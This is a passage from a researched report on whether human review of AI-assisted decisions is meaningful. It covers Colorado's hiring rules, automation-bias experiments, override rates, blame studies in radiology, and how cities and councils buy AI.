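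Both standards came with a presumption against the employer. In August, the department proposed to presume material influence if three conditions were met: the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it or it filtered what the decision-maker saw, and the result was consistent with it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a note from an employment law firm, explains that a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top of it would trigger the presumption. The employer could then offer evidence to rebut it.

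The department chose Standard 2 when it revised the rules on 6 October, and the attorney general adopted a further version on 19 November. Staney (2026) quotes parts of the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, and notes that the text was not yet formally final in early December. The table compares the versions.

| Version | What triggers the presumption | Evidence that can answer it |
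|---|---|---|
| August, Standard 1 | The decision-maker sees the output, or it filters what they see, and the result matches it | A judgement recorded before the output was available, proof that the decision-maker never saw it, or a fixed cut-off applied consistently |
| August, Standard 2 | The same | An independent review of substantial other information that supports the result, by someone with the authority and knowledge to decide |
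| October | The decision-maker sees the output and the result matches it | An independent review of substantial information, consistently applied cut-offs, or other evidence from the time of the decision |
| November, as Staney quotes it | The employer reviews the output before or during the decision | An independent review by someone with the necessary time, authority and expertise, or a decision that departs from the output |

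The evidence listed under Standard 1 would have been harder to manufacture. If a recruiter records a judgement before the score appears, timestamps can confirm the order, and the score cannot have affected that judgement. Under Standard 2, the recruiter can see the score first and explain afterwards that the interview mattered more. The November text partly makes up for this by including the question of whether the recruiter had the time reasonably necessary for an independent review, which a log can help to establish.

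In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager interviews each candidate, examines their work and looks at an AI score. Because the manager saw the score, the rules presume that it had a material influence, though the manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the rebuttal fails. Staney argues that few recruiting teams could produce evidence of such a review today, because they have measured how fast recruiters work but not how they decide.

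### What business and consumer groups objected to

Business groups mostly wanted the law to cover less. In July CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, complained that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's and asked the department to tighten it. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that on 26 October, the day of the public hearing, business groups also complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply.

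The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, made a stronger argument against the presumption. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argued that the October draft confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the tool would trigger the presumption, so an accurate tool would cause an employer more trouble than a poor one. If the tool and an independent reviewer agreed on 90 applicants in 100, the draft would presume influence in all 90 cases, even if the reviewer had ignored the score every time.

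This is a fair criticism of agreement as evidence. But a presumption only decides who has to provide the proof, and the employer is the one that knows how its recruiters work. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to show what a recruiter was thinking, which is close to the problem that researchers in New York could not overcome. Crenshaw proposed dropping the matching test and asking directly whether the decision-maker had authority, understood the subject and reviewed other information independently. Those are sensible questions, and the department already allowed employers to raise them in reply. If the state had to prove the answers, an employer that kept no records would be in a stronger position than one that did.

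The November text, as Staney quotes it, drops the matching test, though not in the way the Chamber wanted. It now presumes influence whenever the employer reviews the score, even if the decision contradicts it. Careful reviewers are no longer at a disadvantage for agreeing with the tool, but every reviewer who looks at the score must be ready to show independent work. An employer that wants to avoid the presumption has a reason to hide the score from its recruiters until they have decided, which would at least change how they decide.

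The presumption may also create a lot of paperwork. Seyfarth, another employment law firm, advised that either of the August standards could require organisations to keep evidence of independent human judgement. A recruiter could satisfy a careless inspector by ticking a box marked "independent review completed" on every file. The ticked box is defensive documentation unless other evidence supports it, such as the time spent or notes on the candidate's work.

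The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, by contrast, urged the department to strengthen the rules. Consumer advocates have reason to be concerned about the choice of Standard 2, because it lets employers argue that a score was one factor among several. If an employer successfully claims that the Act does not cover its technology, people cannot use the Act's rights to correct data or request a review.

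### The reviewer an applicant can ask for

Colorado's Act also gives humans a role after a decision has gone against someone. A rejected applicant may ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". Applicants have this right because the Act covers the tool, so providing the review does not take the tool outside the Act.

The Colorado General Assembly defined the reviewer in some detail. The employer must designate someone with authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision. That person:

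- "considers relevant, available primary evidence";
- "is trained to conduct the review";
- "does not default to the system output";
- "has access to sufficient information to understand" the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors that produced it.

Crenshaw told the department that the statute requires "only" review by a trained individual with authority to override the decision. This summary wrongly omits the requirements that the reviewer consider the primary evidence, have access to information and not default to the output. These are the three requirements that a nominal human would fail. The retail chain would need only a morning to give its recruiter a certificate and the power to change the list, but a recruiter who sees only the list has no primary evidence to consider.

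The Chamber was right that the department's rules went further than the statute. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, called, where feasible, for a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the employer had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The draft also banned the use of automated decision-making technology to assist in the review. None of these conditions appears in the Act. They may be reasonable ways to ensure that a reviewer does not default to the system's output, which is the kind of clarification the Act allows. But an employer could fairly regard the ban on automated help as a new rule.

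The August draft required less than the statute in one respect. It described a shop that refuses a customer a store credit card after software assesses the application. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the shop's threshold, and confirms the refusal. According to the draft, the reviewer need not examine the underlying evidence. The statute requires reviewers to consider the available primary evidence, so the example is hard to reconcile with it unless the credit score counts as such evidence. This kind of review also cannot reveal that the software's settings were unfair, because it only confirms that the software followed them.

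Employers can also do less by arguing that a review is not "commercially reasonable". The August draft listed factors to weigh, including the harm to the person, the size of the deployer, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. The deployer had to prove that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumed a review to be reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing, but it did not make clear whether losing the chance of one job would qualify. A retailer that rejects 580 people for each vacancy could argue that it cannot afford to review them all, although only those who ask are entitled to a review.

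The draft also required a record of each review, covering the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available, and a written justification of the result. Such a record could help an inspector tell whether a reviewer spent twenty minutes or twenty seconds on an application, which a general policy on human oversight could not.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's duties. Applicants gain no new right to sue under it, though they keep their existing rights under discrimination law. Until 2030, the attorney general generally has to give an employer 60 days to correct a violation before bringing a case, unless the violation cannot be corrected or was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the work in its first financial year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee. According to Staney, the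 AI company xAI has challenged the law, and a court order prevents the state from enforcing it until two weeks after the judge rules.

From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought against deployers and how often it has given them time to correct a violation. These reports will provide the first official figures on how the Act works. They will not include employers that privately decided their recruiter's judgement outweighed the score and were never investigated.

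## Whether the required human catches errors, and who is blamed

Colorado's rules cover whether a reviewer had the time, authority and expertise to disagree with a machine. A reviewer with all three can still approve the machine's mistakes because of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in clinical software. Green doubted that human oversight makes government algorithms safe, mainly because of experiments on automation bias.

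Even conscientious reviewers can develop the habit, because checking takes effort and a good system is usually right. Someone who checks a little less each week may see no bad results for months. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. They argue that serious failures may be too rare to correct this gap, though they offer this as a framework and present no new data.

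Many organisations depend on such reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

### Experiments with faulty advice

Some of the clearest measurements come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. With each image they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

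The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Each gap partly reflects help from correct suggestions, so the figures don't isolate the harm from wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong for 30% of the later images. Radiologists using a tool that errs once in a hundred images would have more reason to trust it and less practice at rejecting its advice, but they might also take more care with real patients. The experiment therefore shows that the effect can be very large, but not how large it is in a clinic.

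Training is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial, held in the summer of 2025, of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

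Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with some faulty advice.

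These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with faulty advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors, or 54% using the adjusted difference. They seem to have resisted many of the errors, but a hospital could not rely on them to catch nearly all of them. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model. A doctor reviewing advice from a more accurate one would see fewer errors, but would not necessarily catch a larger share of them.

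Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT's advice, so the result cannot show whether faulty advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals which suggests that it is. Wrong recommendations made the participants much less accurate than without AI. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check independently, and that explanations of the machine's reasoning do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers. At the retail chain, a recruiter can check a claim about an applicant's qualifications in seconds, but has no quick way to check a score of 43 out of 100.

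### The Joint Research Centre's study of biased recommendations

A further problem in hiring and lending is that the reviewer may be prejudiced too. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, examined this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To simulate job performance, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To simulate loan repayment, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much of it to return to the lender. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used sex and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models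 left out sex and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from a fair model, and the rest received recommendations from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to sex and nationality.

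The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women over otherwise similar men. The fair model removed that tendency, and the generic one led them to favour men instead. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

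However, even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice. Even so, the generic model's small influence was enough to change which sex the professionals favoured.

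The warning about discrimination had no visible effect, which is discouraging for rules that rely on making reviewers aware of a system's flaws. But the professionals were not paid to be fair, and the generic models predicted performance more accurately, at least on the data the researchers had used to build them. A professional who wanted to earn more therefore had no reason to distrust them. Real recruiters may face similar pressure. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

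Reviewers in another hiring experiment followed the AI more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which people chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason besides the AI's suggestions to prefer one of them over another. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had stated their own preferences beforehand.

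Too little reliance can also make a reviewer useless. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but most of that advantage disappeared when doctors decided how to use its answers. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that overseers can introduce errors into output that was accurate or fair.

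Reviewers do better when they have information the AI lacks. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in the United States used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. They were less likely to follow the score when it was incorrect, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could also consider what the caller had told them. The retail chain's recruiter sees only a ranked list and has no comparable information.

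### Override rates and review times

Outside experiments, researchers seldom know which of a machine's results were wrong, so they often count how many a reviewer changed. One such count comes from Poland's employment offices, which from 2014 to 2019 used a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help each person could receive. The formula was a simple set of rules rather than AI, but the same question about oversight applies. Software recommended a group based on the answers to 24 questions, 16 of which a caseworker entered during an interview. Caseworkers made the final choice and changed fewer than 4% of the recommendations.

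That rate could reflect either inattentive caseworkers or a good system. Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then

*override rate = ed + (1 − e)f*.

In a yes-or-no decision, the share of results still wrong after review is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. The invented cases below all have an override rate of 4%.

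| Case | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Correct results changed | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, excellent reviewer | 4% | All | None | 0% |
| Bad system, inattentive reviewer | 40% | 1 in 10 | None | 36% |
| Good system, reviewer who changes results at random | 4% | 4 in 100 | 4 in 100 | 7.7% |

In the last case, the organisation would make fewer mistakes without the reviewer. A regulator that demanded a higher override rate could make this worse, because reviewers can easily meet the target by changing results at random.

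The Polish figure also has problems. Caseworkers had to give a justification only if they departed from the recommendation, which made agreement the easier choice. The labour ministry kept the formula secret, so caseworkers could not see how it weighed the answers. Some influenced the result by adjusting the answers they entered, and the official rate does not count these hidden overrides. It is also unclear what would have counted as an error. The law required the offices to match help to individual needs, but the ministry had tuned the formula to put chosen proportions of people into each group, initially 20%, 60% and 20%.

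Other obstacles came from how the offices worked. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reported that the rules made it hard to change a person's category. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how Polish caseworkers oversaw the system. Teaching caseworkers about automation bias would address few of these obstacles.

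Review times can be more revealing, because they limit what a reviewer could have read. The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records from Cigna, a large American health insurer. Software marked claims for tests and treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

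Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records. "We literally click and submit," one said. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and regulators said they expected that doctor to examine the records. Nobody could examine records in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that the review was nominal, even without an override rate.

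The case also gives a rare account of how a company dealt with doubt about what a legal duty required. A former executive who helped design the system said colleagues thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone" and asked the legal department, which approved it. The executive was anonymous, and one person's account cannot show how other insurers decide, but it fits Edelman's description of how organisations define vague duties.

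Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system helped it pay routine claims faster. It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna health plan members then sued in California, accusing the company of failing to review claims thoroughly and fairly. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

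Appeals did little to reveal mistakes. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against these refusals, which typically involved a few hundred dollars. One patient who did, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, lost his first appeal over a $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and found that it had been medically necessary. If most patients pay the bill, a low rate of successful appeals is as hard to interpret as a low override rate.

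### How mock jurors assign blame

A reviewer has more reason to check carefully if careful checking reduces the blame for a mistake. A series of American experiments tested this by asking members of the public to judge a radiologist who missed something on a scan. The experiments measure only how an AI system's output changes the blame for the same human error, whereas Elish wrote about blame that belongs to a wider system.

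Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the first study. Of its 1,334 participants, 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The other 682 read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

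The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. The control version did not mention AI. In two versions the AI had also missed the abnormality, and one of these disclosed an error rate: 1% of the scans the AI called clear were actually abnormal. In the other two the AI had found the abnormality, and one of these disclosed that half of the AI's alarms were false. The results below come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a report in the radiology trade press.

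| Version | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In every version of one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. Participants blamed the radiologist much more often when an AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. Telling them that half of the AI's alarms were false brought blame back to roughly the level without AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, participants did not clearly blame the radiologist less than without AI, unless they were told how rarely it missed one. The effects of disclosure were weaker for lung cancer, where the fall in blame from 78.7% to 73.1% could easily be chance because each version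 had only about 130 participants.

Michael Bernstein, the lead author, thinks people may regard AI as almost infallible and become more sympathetic to a radiologist once they learn that it isn't. This explanation fits the disclosure about false alarms, but it fits the other disclosure less well because a 1% error rate makes the AI look very reliable. Participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if such a good system missed it.

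The extra blame for contradicting a correct AI could encourage radiologists to look harder at any scan it flags, but it could also encourage them to stop disagreeing with it. If half of the alarms are false, a radiologist who accepts them all will send many healthy patients for further tests. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that fear of blame pushes radiologists in this direction and that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of the follow-up. This is the same defensive medicine that economists found in hospital records, except that an AI alarm now prompts the test.

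Jurors also see a biased selection of disagreements between radiologists and AI, because a radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm does not end up in court over it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that jurors find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out. When an AI has flagged the scan, the patient's lawyer can add that the radiologist was warned at the time.

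People judge treatment decisions similarly in some respects. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave participants the case of a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed her. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, who rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was. The study included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

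In all three groups, a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose received lower ratings than one who accepted it. Among the Americans, the average rating was 4.74 for the doctor who rejected the advice and 5.45 for the one who accepted it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had found the same pattern among 2,000 American adults. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, doctors received similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected its advice.

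Rejecting advice to give the standard dose also means giving a non-standard one, so those comparisons mix two things people may dislike. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the AI's influence. Among the Americans, a doctor who gave the non-standard dose scored 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if it had advised against it. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 without it. The AI's agreement therefore raised the score by about 0.4 points in either case. The German adults gave clear credit for the AI's agreement only when the doctor gave the standard dose, and the German doctors only when the doctor gave the non-standard one. The credit did not depend on whether the doctor had checked the advice.

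### Whether a second reading is care or ritual

A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested the effect of workflow, which the radiologist can control. According to its abstract, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone who is bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

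In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it. The error and the harm were the same in both. Of the 142 participants given the single-reading version, 106 (about 75%) sided with the patient. Of the 140 given the two-reading version, 74 (53%) did, close to the 56% who had blamed the radiologist in the earlier study's version without AI. The difference between the two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance.

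The first reading can reasonably count as real care. A radiologist who reaches a conclusion before seeing the AI's result cannot be influenced by it at that stage, which matters if bad advice can reduce accuracy as much as it did in the mammography experiment. Colorado's first proposed standard relied on the same idea when it gave weight to a judgement that someone had recorded before seeing the score. The jurors' leniency is also consistent with negligence law, which allows for mistakes that careful doctors make.

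But the second reading could also become a formality that protects the doctor from blame. The participants credited radiologists for it without any evidence that it helps them find more bleeds, much as the American judges whom Krieger and colleagues studied credited employers for having policies without asking whether they worked. A busy radiologist could glance at each scan, record "no bleeding" and then open the AI's result, and the hospital's log would still contain two readings. If many hospitals adopted the two-reading routine on their lawyers' advice, it might become the professional custom, and a radiologist who read each scan once, but carefully, would look negligent.

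Another possible reason is that participants who heard that the radiologist had looked twice and seen nothing concluded that the bleed was hard to see. Penn State notes that the study did not investigate why the jurors judged as they did.

Researchers would need to compare the accuracy of double reading with that of a single reading to decide whether double reading is worthwhile. In an interview with the managed care journal AJMC (2026), Bernstein discussed a study in which the same radiologists would read the same cases with different AI workflows. The researchers would have to know from other evidence which patients were bleeding. They would also have to report results separately for scans where the AI was right, missed a bleed or raised a false alarm, because double reading could help in some of these cases and do harm in others.

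In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed and the AI finds 45. Radiologists who see the AI's result first trust it too much and find only one of the five bleeds it missed. Those who read the scan before seeing the AI's result find four, and keep to their opinion when the AI disagrees. Double reading would then help three more patients for every 1,000 extra readings, which would take 50 hours at three minutes each.

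A radiologist who has already written "no bleeding" may be reluctant to admit a mistake and more inclined to dismiss a correct alarm. If that happened with just three of the 45 bleeds the AI found, double reading would save no one. A fair test should also include radiologists who read each scan twice with the AI's result visible both times. If they did equally well, the benefit would come from the extra time rather than from forming an independent opinion.

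Accuracy data could show whether the second reading is useful, but not whether real juries would reward it. Participants in these studies read a short description and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing lawyers and expert witnesses and must reach a verdict together. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, but Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the follow-up, argues that the findings can still help a hospital decide whether to settle, so they may affect what injured patients receive even if no jury hears the case.

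The experiments show even less about how doctors behave. Every scenario starts after a patient has been harmed, while a doctor reading a scan must also consider how likely harm is. No radiologist in these studies changed how they worked, and many may not know how jurors would judge them. Tacconelli and colleagues expect legal risk to affect doctors mostly indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers.

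Participants in the radiology experiments judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The results therefore cannot show how jurors would divide the blame if they could also hold responsible the AI's developer, or the hospital that bought the tool and set the time radiologists had for each scan.

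## What public bodies do when they buy AI

When an organisation buys an AI tool, it settles much of what a reviewer can later do, since the contract determines whether the buyer can see test results, read the logs or switch off a feature. Public bodies are easier to study as buyers than companies are, because they follow written purchasing rules and usually have to answer information requests.

In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of what public bodies do when they buy AI. They interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities, mostly from technology and innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. All seven cities already used AI from vendors, for example to detect gunshots, answer residents' questions or allocate services. Five had no capacity to build their own.

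### How a public purchase works

Suppose a city wants software that sorts benefit applications by urgency. Officials define the problem and set a budget, then publish a request for proposals that lists what the software must do. Vendors submit bids, a committee scores them, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. In some cities the council must approve the contract in public. When the contract expires, the city renews it, invites new bids or stops using the software.

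The city can add oversight terms at each of these points. It can ask bidders for error rates for different groups of applicants and award points for good answers. The contract can give the city access to the logs, the right to test the software, and notice of updates, and can set out who pays if an applicant sues for discrimination. Renewal is the city's best chance to act on what it has learned, if someone has measured how the software performed.

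One procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues how her city had scored an earlier technology purchase. Ten employees gave each bid between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a demonstration. Under such a system, a vendor earns no points for safety testing unless it is one of the criteria. The cities' ordinary software reviews covered security, ease of use and compatibility, but usually not whether a system's predictions would be valid for local residents.

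Cities also had to sign a contract before they could try systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. Once harm appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated, but cities often did not renegotiate. One city was struggling to reach a vendor when it discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

### Purchases that skip review

Many acquisitions never go through these steps. The table shows the main routes that the city employees described.

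| Route | Why it can escape review | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Free tool | There is no payment to approve | An employee used a free transcription service that risked passing residents' information to the vendor |
| Gift | The city does not treat it as a purchase | In some cities, donated AI never reached the procurement department |
| Small purchase | Staff can buy it with a city payment card | Employees took out cheap subscriptions without telling anyone |
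| Another government's contract | The city adopts terms that others negotiated | Cities often could not add their own AI terms |
| New feature in existing software | The contract is already in force | Vendors added AI to office software that the city could not easily do without |

The best-known gift of AI software to a public body came to light in 2018. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how the New Orleans police used predictive software donated by its maker, Palantir. Because the city paid nothing, the deal did not trigger a council debate, and key council members did not know about it.

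Spending thresholds are meant to help officials concentrate on the riskiest purchases, and price was once a reasonable guide to risk. It is a poor guide for AI, since a free chatbot can process the same confidential file as an expensive system. The thresholds are also clear. When an employee buys a subscription below the limit, the purchase avoids review because of its price, not because the law is unclear, so a more precise definition of AI would not bring it under review.

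Some cities had made it hard to acquire AI without a review. One centrally reviewed every deal with a vendor, including donations. Another added an AI review to the online system its employees already used for purchases, so that reviewers would catch nearly everything. In a third city, however, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting the technology staff.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal bidding. Their interviews make this plausible but cannot establish the proportion, because the researchers spoke to only a few people in each city and nobody seemed to have a complete list of the city's AI. One employee believed their city had never bought any AI, while colleagues described purchases it had made. The sample was also weighted towards large cities, which probably have more specialists than most.

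### What vendors refuse and who can say no

Three of the seven cities had already changed their purchasing for AI. They and others drew on templates from the GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments. The coalition's FactSheet has 23 questions for vendors on topics such as training data, test conditions and performance. Its template contract terms require vendors to have a plan for incidents, correct failures and let the government monitor the system.

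Vendors often refused to answer cities' questions. They cited intellectual property to withhold training data, accuracy figures for different demographic groups, and information about copyrighted material in the training data. Some would not say whether they would train their models on a city's data. Others refused to let cities switch off new AI features or see data collected on their residents.

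A vendor's refusal to share information had different consequences in different cities. When a vendor told one technology director that basic performance information was "proprietary", she stopped the purchase. Her city council had adopted a policy that made AI review mandatory and did not allow that answer. Elsewhere, reviewers could object to a sale but not block it, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. A purchasing reviewer without that power resembles the nominal human in a hiring process.

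Even when staff could get information about a system, they did not always know how to judge it. A privacy specialist could ask for a system's R-squared, a measure of how closely its predictions fit the data, but did not know what value would be good enough. In another city, the team buying a chatbot never discussed with the vendor the risk that the chatbot would invent information.

Some cities also made real improvements. One vendor openly described the conditions in which its drone system was inaccurate, and the city rewrote its policy to avoid using the system in those conditions. A city received no performance results for the gunshot detector it had bought and no advice on how to measure performance, so its employees devised their own measures. These are examples of safety investment, but the interviews cannot show how often cities make such efforts or whether the efforts made residents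 safer.

### What vendors disclose in writing

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Vendors described the purpose of their products well, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets earned the top score on this. But 22 earned the lowest score for training data, and 21 reported no performance results, although 18 of those 21 named a measure such as accuracy.

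The figures that vendors did give were hard to use. One vendor reported 90% accuracy in internal testing without describing the test. Asked about performance, another reported how much time its product saved on writing reports. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare products. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. The city would still have to find out who carries out the review and what they can change.

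This pattern has several possible explanations. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable register, and some vendors saw them as advertising. Others feared that competitors would read whatever they disclosed, since public records laws can expose documents sent to a government. Many vendors also build on another company's model and do not know what data went into it, so they could not fully answer questions about that data even if a law specified what to disclose.

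The coalition mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, not whether it is accurate. This encourages vendors to write defensively, because a vague answer counts as much as a measured one. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation. In one case, an agency assured a vendor that the questions were not a trap, and the vendor gave an imperfect but candid answer. The researchers volunteered in the coalition, which gave them good access but may also have made them more hopeful about the FactSheet.

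### English councils and Amsterdam

In *Spending wisely*, Machirori and Studman (2024) found similar problems in English local government. Their study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, drew on interviews with 29 experts from 19 organisations and a workshop with 17 participants. The institute had earlier reviewed 16 pieces of law and guidance for councils that buy AI and found more than 50 terms for ideas related to social benefit. The documents gave buyers no standard way to weigh value for money against fairness or openness.

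This is clearer evidence of harm from ambiguity than the American interviews, because staff had to spend time working out what the guidance meant before they could apply it. But the interviewees also described problems that better wording would not solve. Councils lacked people who could test a supplier's claims, so suppliers ended up marking "their own homework". A few large companies dominated the market, and councils could end up in long contracts that were hard to leave. Some suppliers exaggerated how widely other councils used their products, knowing that councils rarely shared information with each other.

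Councils were also unsure how to get compensation when a product failed. In response to such findings, the Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* offers questions and prompts for staff to use when buying AI and managing contracts. These are tied to councils' existing equality and data protection duties.

Amsterdam's procurement strategy requires vendors to follow the city's rules on transparency, data ownership and risk management, and to show how they will involve citizens, according to *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025). The requirements alone do not show how many vendors accepted them or changed a product.

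### Court orders and political blame

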